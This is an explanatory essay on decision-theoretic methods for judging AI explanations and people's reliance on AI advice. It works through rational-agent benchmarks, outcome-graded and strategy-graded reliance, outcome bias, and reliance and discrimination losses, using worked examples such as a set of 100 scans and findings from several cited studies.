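# Limits of rational-agent standards for judging AI explanations and people's reliance on AI

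## How the rational-agent standard works

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. A radiologist, for instance, may see a program's assessment of a chest X-ray before she writes her own. This keeps a human in control, and many people also expect the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Many systems explain their recommendations with a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction, a list of influential features, or a similar past case.

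A hospital that buys such a system will want to know whether the explanations helped its staff and whether the staff relied on the AI sensibly. Both questions are hard to answer from the results alone. If the radiologist follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, she may have been careless, or she may have made the best choice available and had bad luck. If accuracy stays the same after the hospital adds explanations, the explanations may be useless, or the staff may have had no room to improve.

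One way to settle such questions is to compare what the person did with what an ideal decision-maker, called a rational agent, would have done with the same information. A rational agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics and economics. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and several co-authors have used it to develop a method for evaluating AI advice. The method is normative rather than descriptive, meaning that it identifies the best choice, not what people actually do.

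### The decision problem

The comparison requires the situation to be written down as a decision problem, which Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) define in general terms in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. A decision problem has a state of the world, $s$, that the person does not know when choosing, such as whether a flight will be late. The person picks an action $a$ from a set of possible ones, and a payoff function $u(a,s)$, also called a scoring rule, assigns a value to each action in each state. Before choosing, the person receives a signal $v$, which is any information correlated with the state, such as case features, an AI prediction or an explanation. A joint distribution $p(v,s)$ gives the probability of each signal occurring together with each state. Summing it over the signals gives the prior $p(s)$, the probability of each state before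 anyone has looked at the case.

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a traveller who must decide whether to book a flight, given an AI's prediction of delay. Booking has a payoff of 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking has a payoff of −0.5 if the flight would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been late. Booking therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the probability of a delay is below about 36%. A traveller who believes the probability is 40% and books anyway has chosen badly, even though the flight will probably leave on time, and even if it does leave on time.

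The rational agent first replaces the prior with a posterior, the probability of each state given the signal it has seen:

$$p(s \mid v) = \frac{p(v,s)}{\sum_{s'} p(v,s')}$$

It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. The average of this payoff over all the signals that might turn up is the rational benchmark:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid v)}\,[u(a,s)]\Big]$$

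No one who has only these signals can beat the benchmark on average. The agent already takes the best available action for each signal, so any other way of responding can at most tie with it, signal by signal and therefore overall. (A person can still get lucky over a short run of cases.)

Now take the signal away. The agent has to pick one action for every case on the strength of the prior, and its expected payoff falls to the rational baseline:

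$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\,[u(a,s)]$$

The difference between the two, $R_V - R_\varnothing$, is the value of the information in the signal. It is measured in the units of the payoff function, such as dollars or correct diagnoses.

Some experiments ask people for a probability instead of an action. Researchers then need a proper scoring rule, a payoff function under which people do best by reporting what they truly believe. Researchers can convert any payoff function into a proper scoring rule by selecting the action that is best given the reported belief and paying the person according to that action's payoff.

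The method applies only when the decision can be scored against a true answer, that answer is uncertain beforehand, and there is a payoff function that makes sense for every participant. Hullman and colleagues therefore exclude studies of emotional responses.

### A worked example: 100 scans

Suppose a specialist (the reader) and an AI each classify 100 scans as normal or abnormal. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Both are right on 65 scans, only the AI on 25, only the reader on 5, and neither on 5. Alone, the reader would score 70 and the AI 90.

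*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models reliance as a decision between two actions, "follow the AI" and "follow the person". The reader sees the AI's answer and has to choose one. Ignoring the individual case then means always taking the same action, and the baseline is the result of whichever action does better overall, which is 90 here.

The choice matters only on the 30 scans where the reader and the AI disagree. Six of these scans show an image artefact, such as a streak that the scanner produced. The reader is right on 4 of those 6 and the AI on the other 2. On the remaining 24 scans, the AI is right 23 times.

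| Scans | Number | AI right | Reader right | Right under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two agree | 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| They disagree, artefact visible | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 (follow the reader) |
| They disagree, no artefact | 24 | 23 | 1 | 23 (follow the AI) |
| All | 100 | 90 | 70 | 92 |

Knowing only that there is a disagreement, the agent gives the AI a probability of 25/30, about 83%, of being the one that is right. Artefacts turn up in 2 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right and in 4 of the 5 where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the sight of an artefact brings the probability down to

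$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{25} \times \tfrac{25}{30}}{\tfrac{6}{30}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and its absence raises the probability to 23/24, about 96%. So the agent follows the reader when it sees an artefact and the AI when it doesn't, and gets 65 + 4 + 23 = 92 scans right. That is the benchmark.

The benchmark is 2 scans above the baseline. A reader who gets 91 correct has therefore achieved half of the gain the information makes possible, although her score looks barely different from what she would get by always following the AI. The benchmark is also below the 95 correct answers that someone could pick out after learning whether the reader or the AI was right in each disagreement. The rational agent misses 3 of those (two artefact scans on which the AI was right and one clean scan on which the reader was right), although it makes the best choice each time given the evidence it has.

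### Three values of an explanation

The example so far contains no explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as one more signal, worth whatever payoff it makes possible or actually produces. On this view, an explanation can describe the model faithfully and please everyone who sees it, yet be worth nothing because it doesn't improve any decision. The paper distinguishes three kinds of value an explanation can have.

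The *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain by making full use of the case. With $X$ for the features of the case, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretical}} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

The formula does not include the explanation. Software computes the explanation from the case and the prediction, so it adds no information for an ideal agent that already has both. It is useful to a person when it helps her use more of the information in the case.

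The *human-complementary value* is the part of the possible gain that people's decisions do not already contain. Researchers collect the decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation, and then calculate how well a rational agent would do if it saw nothing but those decisions:

$$\Delta_{\text{complementary}} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

The *behavioural value* is the change in payoff when real people get the explanation. If $B$ is their average payoff with it and $B_{\neg E}$ their average payoff without it,

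$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B - B_{\neg E}$$

and the way to estimate it is an experiment that assigns the explanation at random.

In the scan example, if the two answers and the artefact are the only signals, the theoretical value is 92 − 90 = 2 scans. If readers without an explanation copy the AI, the human-complementary value is also 2. If they already watch for artefacts, it is 0 and no explanation can improve their performance. Suppose the readers who copy the AI are given a heat map that draws their attention to the artefact. If they learn to overrule the AI exactly when the artefact is present, the behavioural value is 2. If the heat map only makes them trust the AI less, and they return to their own answer on every scan, their score drops from 90 to 70 and the behavioural value is −20.

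The 90 above comes from choosing between always following the AI and always following the reader. The 2025 paper instead uses the best single action under the prior as its baseline, such as calling every scan normal, so a "value" in that paper is measured from a different zero point.

Guo and colleagues apply the calculation to a large set of hospital chest X-rays. A physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5, so the agent orders a biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds one half. If each X-ray is treated as a separate signal with one recorded outcome, the agent memorises the outcomes and scores perfectly. The researchers therefore group similar images into clusters and accept a clustering only if the agent does about as well on images left out of the estimate as on those used in it.

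The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for improvement. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, though the "human" decisions came from a rule-based program that read radiologists' reports. Guo and colleagues then calculated what four common kinds of explanation contributed by themselves. Two score the importance of features, and two show a comparable patient. None held much information that the human decisions lacked. To help, these explanations would have to get the physician to see more in the X-ray.

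The three values are most useful when an experiment has disappointing results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and whether product reviews were positive. Without explanations, people were poor at spotting fake reviews. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, so much of the gain from an explanation may not come from its content. In the product-review task, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Almost none of those explanations carried information that people's own decisions lacked, and Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure. Because they already knew the results, this is a plausible diagnosis but does not yet show that the method can predict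 failures.

### Why researchers wanted a standard

Results like the product-review one are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo and colleagues describe this as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes.) People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI, which is the baseline in the scan example, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

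Results vary widely around the averages. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people sorting pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help from an AI that was itself 73% accurate. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

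The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before almost every AI system in current use. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. The finding on explanations is indirect because it rests largely on comparing experiments that included explanations with those that did not.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a newer and more direct test ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). It pools 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, and compares people who got AI advice with an explanation to people who got the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but very small. The estimate is also less certain than the interval suggests, because studies with a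 high risk of bias reported larger gains. Their effect was 0.28, compared with 0.05 in the low-risk studies, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

The evidence in medicine looks no more settled. Of 13 studies in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 5 found that explanations improved performance, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. It is also unclear whether more fluent explanations would help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully changing accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because much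 of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Explanations may, however, work better when people also get feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which experiments in the 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 papers included such a condition. When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, the estimate was 0.30 above the better of the two, though this rests on 24 effect sizes and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. It is still a good reason not to judge explanations in general by the averages.

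An average gain close to zero is hard to interpret on its own. The cases may have held little useful information, people may have already extracted it, or they may have had access to it and failed to use it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but comparing accuracy with and without explanations can't distinguish between them. The benchmark and the three values are meant to do that.

Researchers judge people's reliance on AI in two ways. Outcome-graded reliance counts it as an error to follow advice that proves wrong or to reject advice that proves right. This is the usual kind in the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed. Strategy-graded reliance, which follows from the rational-agent standard, counts it as an error to follow either the AI or the person when the information available at the time made the other more likely to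 be right.

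## Calling reliance wrong because the advice was wrong

Outcome grading has four possible verdicts:

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Judging reliance by whether the advice was wrong is attractive because experimenters already know the right answers and can turn a vague worry about people trusting machines too much into a count. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when doing so is undesirable. Counting wrong outputs is much easier than deciding when delegation is undesirable.

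### The measures in use

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered each question in at least two steps. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The first answer matters because people often agree with an AI without being influenced by it. If a radiologist misses a tumour before seeing that the AI missed it too, the AI did not cause her mistake.

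Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three groups. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view: they apply the table above to the final answer and disregard the first one. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI started out both right or both wrong, and it yields two rates:

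- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person stuck to the first answer.

The remaining two studies take the dominance view, which is about whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. In this view, dropping a wrong answer because the AI gave the right one is called "beneficial over-reliance".

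Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance, eight underreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Every one of these measures compares the person's choice with the correct answer, and none compares it with what the person could have known. (The review covers only studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance, so the counts don't show how common such measurement is in research on AI advice generally.)

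Researchers also differ on what to count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis describe it in one place as agreeing with wrong advice, whatever the person's first answer was. Their formula is narrower. It counts the cases in which the advice led someone to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed.

### Fok and Weld's objections

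Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) introduced the terms "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" because they thought researchers were using "appropriate reliance" to mean two different things. They have two objections to grading by outcome.

One problem with calling reliance wrong because the advice was wrong is that the verdict depends on something nobody knows when making the choice. If a patient goes to the best doctor in the world and the treatment fails, it would be strange to say that she picked the wrong doctor. This is less of a problem for researchers, who can wait for the results, as they do when they calculate anyone's accuracy. Fok and Weld accept that complementary performance has the same limitation. It matters more to the person deciding whether to rely on the AI, who can't follow the instruction "Follow the AI when it is right" because she doesn't yet know whether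 it is right.

The other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the same decision can count as appropriate reliance or overreliance under outcome grading. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications to a bank. The AI predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer approves both, but one borrower defaults. Under outcome grading, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other. Neither more care nor a better explanation of the AI's prediction would have helped her tell the two apart, because their applications were identical.

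Fok and Weld also imagine a task on which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI. Over 100,000 such cases, she can expect it to be wrong about once, and outcome grading would count following it in that case as overreliance. If she relied on her own answers instead, she would make around 40,000 mistakes.

Strategy-graded reliance keeps the table's four verdicts but relabels the rows "the AI can be expected to do better than the person" and "the AI can be expected to do worse". Both loan approvals then get the same verdict, and following the 99.999% AI is appropriate even when it fails.

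A person's expectations should depend on what she takes into account, and Fok and Weld consider several possibilities. If she considers only track records, she should always follow whichever has the better record, herself or the AI, so the two together can never beat the better one alone. She may do better if she also considers the particular case. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that it is usually right but goes wrong there. The recommendation itself can also be informative. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, she can accept its alarms and scrutinize only the cases it clears. She could also use the AI's explanation, though Fok and Weld argue that this seldom adds much unless the explanation lets her verify the answer.

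A strategy that is good in theory does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld warn that if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI, the pair may perform worse. Anyone who judges reliance by its expected results therefore has to say whether the expectation is the person's own, which may be badly mistaken, or one that the evidence supports.

### The labels applied to the 100 scans

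The example of the specialist and the 100 scans shows how much the choice of grading matters. On 30 of the scans she and the AI disagree, and the AI is right on 25 of those. Compare three ways in which she might use the advice, assuming that she first makes up her own mind about each scan:

| | Always follows the AI | Follows the AI unless she sees an artefact | Always keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
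| Correct final answers | 90 | 92 | 70 |
| Switches from a right to a wrong answer | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps a wrong answer despite right advice | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 25 of 25 (100%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Now suppose the artefacts do not show up on her screen. Her best policy is then to follow the AI every time. Outcome grading still counts her as overrelying on 5 scans, and her relative self-reliance is zero, the lowest possible score.

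The traditional view disregards her first answer, so it counts more cases as overreliance. It adds another 5 scans on which she and the AI were both wrong and she accepted advice she already agreed with, bringing her total to 10. By Raees and Papangelis's formula, her overreliance is 5 out of 30, or 17%. As a share of all the wrong advice she received, it is 10 out of 10. The same conduct can therefore look like a modest lapse or a complete failure, depending on the study's definition.

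Even when the reader can see the artefacts and follows the best policy, outcome grading counts three errors against her on the scans where she and the AI disagree.

### Perfect reliance with different results

A spotless record, for its part, says little about how well the decisions turn out. Fok and Weld imagine a task in which people sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery can do this with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. The AI manages only 10%, but its explanations are so easy to check that both of them can always tell whether it is right. They accept its answer when it is right and otherwise work out their own. Avery ends up with an accuracy of

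$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

and Blake with

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

Avery and Blake both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet Avery is right on 82% of the images and Blake on 55%. When Blake rejects a wrong answer and gives another wrong one, this still counts as appropriate reliance. The problem doesn't show up with the scans because they allow only two answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one must give the right one. With 1,000 categories, someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose any of 998 other wrong ones.

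Strategy grading shares the shortcoming that Fok and Weld attribute to outcome grading. Avery and Blake both follow the AI exactly when it can be expected to do better than they can, so their strategies are faultless as well. They differ in their skill at sorting images, which no measure of reliance captures by itself. The example better supports Fok and Weld's other recommendation, to look at the overall performance of the person and the AI together.

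### A better score without better judgement

Overall performance can also mislead when researchers present it as a measure of appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a multi-modal AI, one that combines different kinds of input, here photographs and technical specifications of used cars. They recruited 240 non-professionals in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Every listing came with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and these verdicts were right 75% of the time, measured against the judgement of three car experts.

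The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then randomly assigned the participants to four groups of 60. The first group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The second also saw the AI's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

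Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a correct final answer. In a task with two options this amounts to the "appropriate" cells of the two-by-two table, since following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the only ways to be correct. It rose from 61.8% in the group that saw the least to 66.9% in the group that saw the most. Taken alone, that would suggest that the additional information had helped people to judge the advice. The rates behind it suggest otherwise:

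| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference between the two rates of following | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |

People who saw more followed the AI more, and did so almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Mishra and colleagues conclude that participants got no better at telling good advice from bad. The score rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right on only a quarter of the listings, the same shift in behaviour would have lowered the score by about 4 points.

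Much of the shift occurred when the verdicts based on photographs and on specifications agreed. For those listings, people who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8% without them, and overruled wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Agreement seems to have reassured them, but it shouldn't have, because the researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

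The figures for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice, because each participant received wrong advice on only four listings. The differences between the four groups were statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice, so the study could have missed a small gain in discernment. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn which cues to trust.

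By strategy grading, though, the additional information helped, because participants could hardly tell good advice from bad and had been following the AI too seldom. Someone who followed it on every listing would have scored 75%, compared with 66.9% for the most successful group. Participants saw the advice from the start, so the experiment does not show how accurate they would have been by themselves, but few of them can have been good enough to justify overruling the AI as often as they did. By outcome grading, the same change counts as more overreliance and less underreliance. With a less accurate AI, the change would have been for the worse.

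### Outcome bias

Psychologists call it outcome bias when people let a decision's result affect how they rate the decision, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* through a series of experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

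One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed and the man had died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions.

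Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. In the rest, they rated the two equally, often because they remembered their earlier answer, so the experiment may well have understated the bias.

The finding came from only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated it with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version of the bypass case. The gap in evaluations between the success and failure versions was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that one should not take the outcome into account, it was still 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

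A researcher can record without bias that someone accepted wrong advice, but calling this "inappropriate" reliance or "overreliance" introduces bias, because those words criticise the choice. A hospital review board that used these terms would make the same mistake as the students, as a matter of policy.

Baron and Hershey gave their students all the information that the physician had, so the result could add nothing, but they do not say that results are always irrelevant. In ordinary life the person judging a decision often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and then a bad result is some evidence that the odds were bad to begin with. People are right to set up inquiries after a space shuttle accident and not after a successful launch. People can also learn about the odds from results when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. Drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck is a reasonable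 way to find out how many are red, although a single card is very little evidence.

### What the labels are good for

Both of these exceptions apply to reliance on AI. A physician may know things about a patient that no researcher has recorded, and her results over many patients are then the best available evidence of whether that knowledge is useful. If she overrules the AI 200 times and is right in 150 of those cases, there is a strong case for letting her continue, even if she can't say what she noticed.

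Another advantage of outcome labels is that they need no assumed prior. To grade a strategy, someone has to estimate how likely the AI and the person each were to be right, given what the person knew. The scan example gives those probabilities, but in a real clinic they have to be estimated, and two careful researchers may reach different estimates and so grade the same choice differently. Outcome grading requires only the right answers, and anyone who has them can repeat the count.

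As the used-car experiment shows, labels from many cases also reveal whether people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, which accuracy conceals. The specialist who watches for artefacts accepts the AI's answer in 23 of the 25 disagreements where it is right (92%) and in 1 of the 5 where it is wrong (20%). With so few wrong answers, the second figure would be unreliable in practice, but luck could not explain a gap of that size if it persisted over thousands of scans. She would have to be responding to something that distinguishes good advice from bad. A reader who accepts everything has a rate of 100% for both, and so shows no discrimination.

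But a lack of discrimination can have more than one cause. Suppose two readers both accept everything and get 90 scans right. One cannot see the artefacts, so she could not have done better. The other can see them but ignores them, and would have got 2 more scans right by using them. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what each could see and how much it was worth, which means building the kind of benchmark that outcome grading was supposed to make unnecessary.

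Averaging over many cases steadies the overreliance rate but does not remove luck from the labels, so the rate settles above zero. If nine in ten borrowers with a certain application repay their loans, a loan officer who approves them all on the AI's advice will accept wrong advice in about one case in ten, however many she handles. A second officer who does the same with riskier applicants, of whom three in four repay, will accept wrong advice in about one case in four, but the higher rate does not show that the second officer is more gullible.

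Sometimes, however, a person can check the advice before acting on it, and then a charge of overreliance may be fair. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the error, so it was not just bad luck, and the lawyers also fail under strategy grading. Whether a check is worth the time is a separate question, but lawyers can be expected to look up their citations. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about programmers who accept insecure code from an AI although they have the expertise to know better.

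Even here, the fault lies in the failure to check. A lawyer who files six unchecked citations that happen to be genuine has taken the same risk, but would not be faulted if judged by the outcome. Careless reliance that ends well also seldom gets into records of real incidents. This limits even a search based on conduct, such as the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, who looked through a database of 1,339 AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate verification.

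How often people are in the lawyers' position depends on the task. In one task that Fok and Weld discuss, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Finding a route is slow but tracing one is quick, so a person has little excuse for accepting a route that runs through a wall. Such a route shows that the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution, so the person has to search for one herself. Questions of fact can be as easy to check when the AI quotes a trusted source.

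In most tasks that researchers study, the explanation does not let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments with AI explanations, on tasks that range from predicting income to spotting fake reviews. They judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer in only 5. In those 5, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining 3 did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and the pattern is so neat that an independent classification would be useful. Still, nobody can check today whether a borrower will default in three years, and a highlighted word in a hotel review does not prove that the review is fake.

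For tasks like these, outcome labels remain useful as data about many choices. They are misleading when used to judge a single choice, or when an organisation treats zero errors as a target that people could reach if they tried. If a hospital ordered its specialist never to give up a right answer for a wrong one, she could be sure of complying only by ignoring the AI, and she would then get 70 scans right instead of 90.

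## Judging reliance by expected payoff

When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI would have done alone, the natural conclusion is that the person relied on the AI too little, because accepting all its recommendations would have produced a better result. Such results are common. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight experiments on AI explanations, and in every one the AI alone would have done better than the people and the AI together.

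Researchers who apply outcome labels to such results tend to reach the opposite diagnosis. They find that people lost most by accepting wrong advice, which makes the problem look like overreliance, as Guo and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on measuring reliance.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues cite. Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The AI, a simple text classifier, was right on 87% of the 320 reviews in the test. Each group consisted of 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each:

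| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review and the AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The same, with similar reviews as examples | 69.7% |
| The same, with a heat map over the words instead | 72.5% |
| The same, with a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate instead | 74.6% |

People in the heat-map group were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, and their answers matched the AI's verdict 78.7% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the AI's right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. One could conclude from the 74% that they should trust the AI less, or from their lower accuracy that they should trust it more.

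Both can be right, since a person can accept bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others. Part of the conflict comes from comparing rates instead of numbers of errors. Wrong verdicts were rare, so accepting 74% of them led to only about 10 errors per 100 reviews, while rejecting 21% of the right ones led to about 18. But even a careful count of errors doesn't establish how often these people should have followed the AI, given what they could see.

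Guo and colleagues also object that the labels treat every error as equally serious. Accepting wrong advice is a small misjudgement if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, and a large one if the person was much more likely to be right.

### The reliance level and the two losses

They solve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. As in the scan example, the person chooses between her own first answer and the AI's.

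Let $y^H$ be the person's own answer, $y^{AI}$ the AI's answer and $a$ the final answer. The reliance level is the probability that she goes with the AI when the two differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^H]$$

The appropriate reliance level, $\gamma^r$, is how much the rational agent relies on the AI when it faces the same choice. A person overrelies if her reliance level is above $\gamma^r$ and underrelies if it is below. Under these definitions, both terms describe her behavior over many cases, so neither applies to how she responds to a single piece of advice.

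Having the right level isn't enough, because she may follow the AI in the wrong cases. To measure this, Guo and colleagues introduce a handicapped version of the rational agent. It has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does, but it can choose the cases. Its expected payoff is the mis-reliant benchmark:

$$R^m(\gamma) = \max_{\text{policies with level } \gamma} \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

To calculate it, a researcher ranks the cases by how much better the AI is expected to do than the person. The agent then accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list down until it has used up its quota.

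The person's actual payoff, $B$, can't be higher than the mis-reliant benchmark as long as she chooses between the same two recommendations on the same information. The mis-reliant benchmark, in turn, can't be higher than the full benchmark, $R$. This splits her shortfall into two parts. Guo and colleagues divide each part by $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline:

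$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m(\gamma) - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the payoff lost by failing to distinguish cases where the AI is the better choice from cases where the person is. A loss of 1 equals the most a rational agent could gain by looking at the individual case.

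### The losses in the 100 scans

In 24 of the 30 disagreements, the scan has no artefact and the rational agent follows the AI, so the appropriate reliance level is 80%. The benchmark is 92 and the baseline is 90, so $\Delta$ is 2.

Suppose a reader also follows the AI on 24 of the 30 scans but picks them at random. On average she gets 20 of the 25 scans on which the AI was right and 1 of the 5 on which she was. With the 65 scans that she and the AI both had right, that makes 86. Compare her with three other readers:

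| | Reliance level | Correct answers | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI unless she sees an artefact | 80% | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the AI on 24 scans at random | 80% | 86 | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 70 | 70 | 11 | 0 |

The random reader has the right reliance level but does worse than the reader who overrelies by accepting everything. An experimenter who reported only reliance levels would wrongly rank the random reader higher.

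Her discrimination loss of 3 represents 6 lost scans out of 100. It looks large because the 6 scans are divided by the only 2 that the agent gains by examining the individual case. If that gain, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, were 12 scans, the same 6 lost scans would give a loss of 0.5. If the artefacts did not show up on her screen, the gap would be zero and neither loss would be defined. Researchers who use the normalised losses should therefore also report them in the original units, especially when the AI is much better than the people.

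Measuring the loss in payoffs still has a clear advantage over measuring how far someone's reliance level is from the appropriate one. Two readers can be equally far from the appropriate level of 80% and lose different amounts. A reader who accepts the AI's answer 6 times too often loses at least 2 scans, because the extra acceptances fall on artefact scans, where the AI still has a one-in-three chance of being right. A reader who accepts it 6 times too seldom loses at least 5.5 scans, because she gives up cases in which the AI is right 96% of the time. If both work in the same department, their average reliance is exactly 80%, and a manager who looks only at the average will see no problem. Guo and colleagues avoid this by calculating the mis-reliant benchmark separately for each person.

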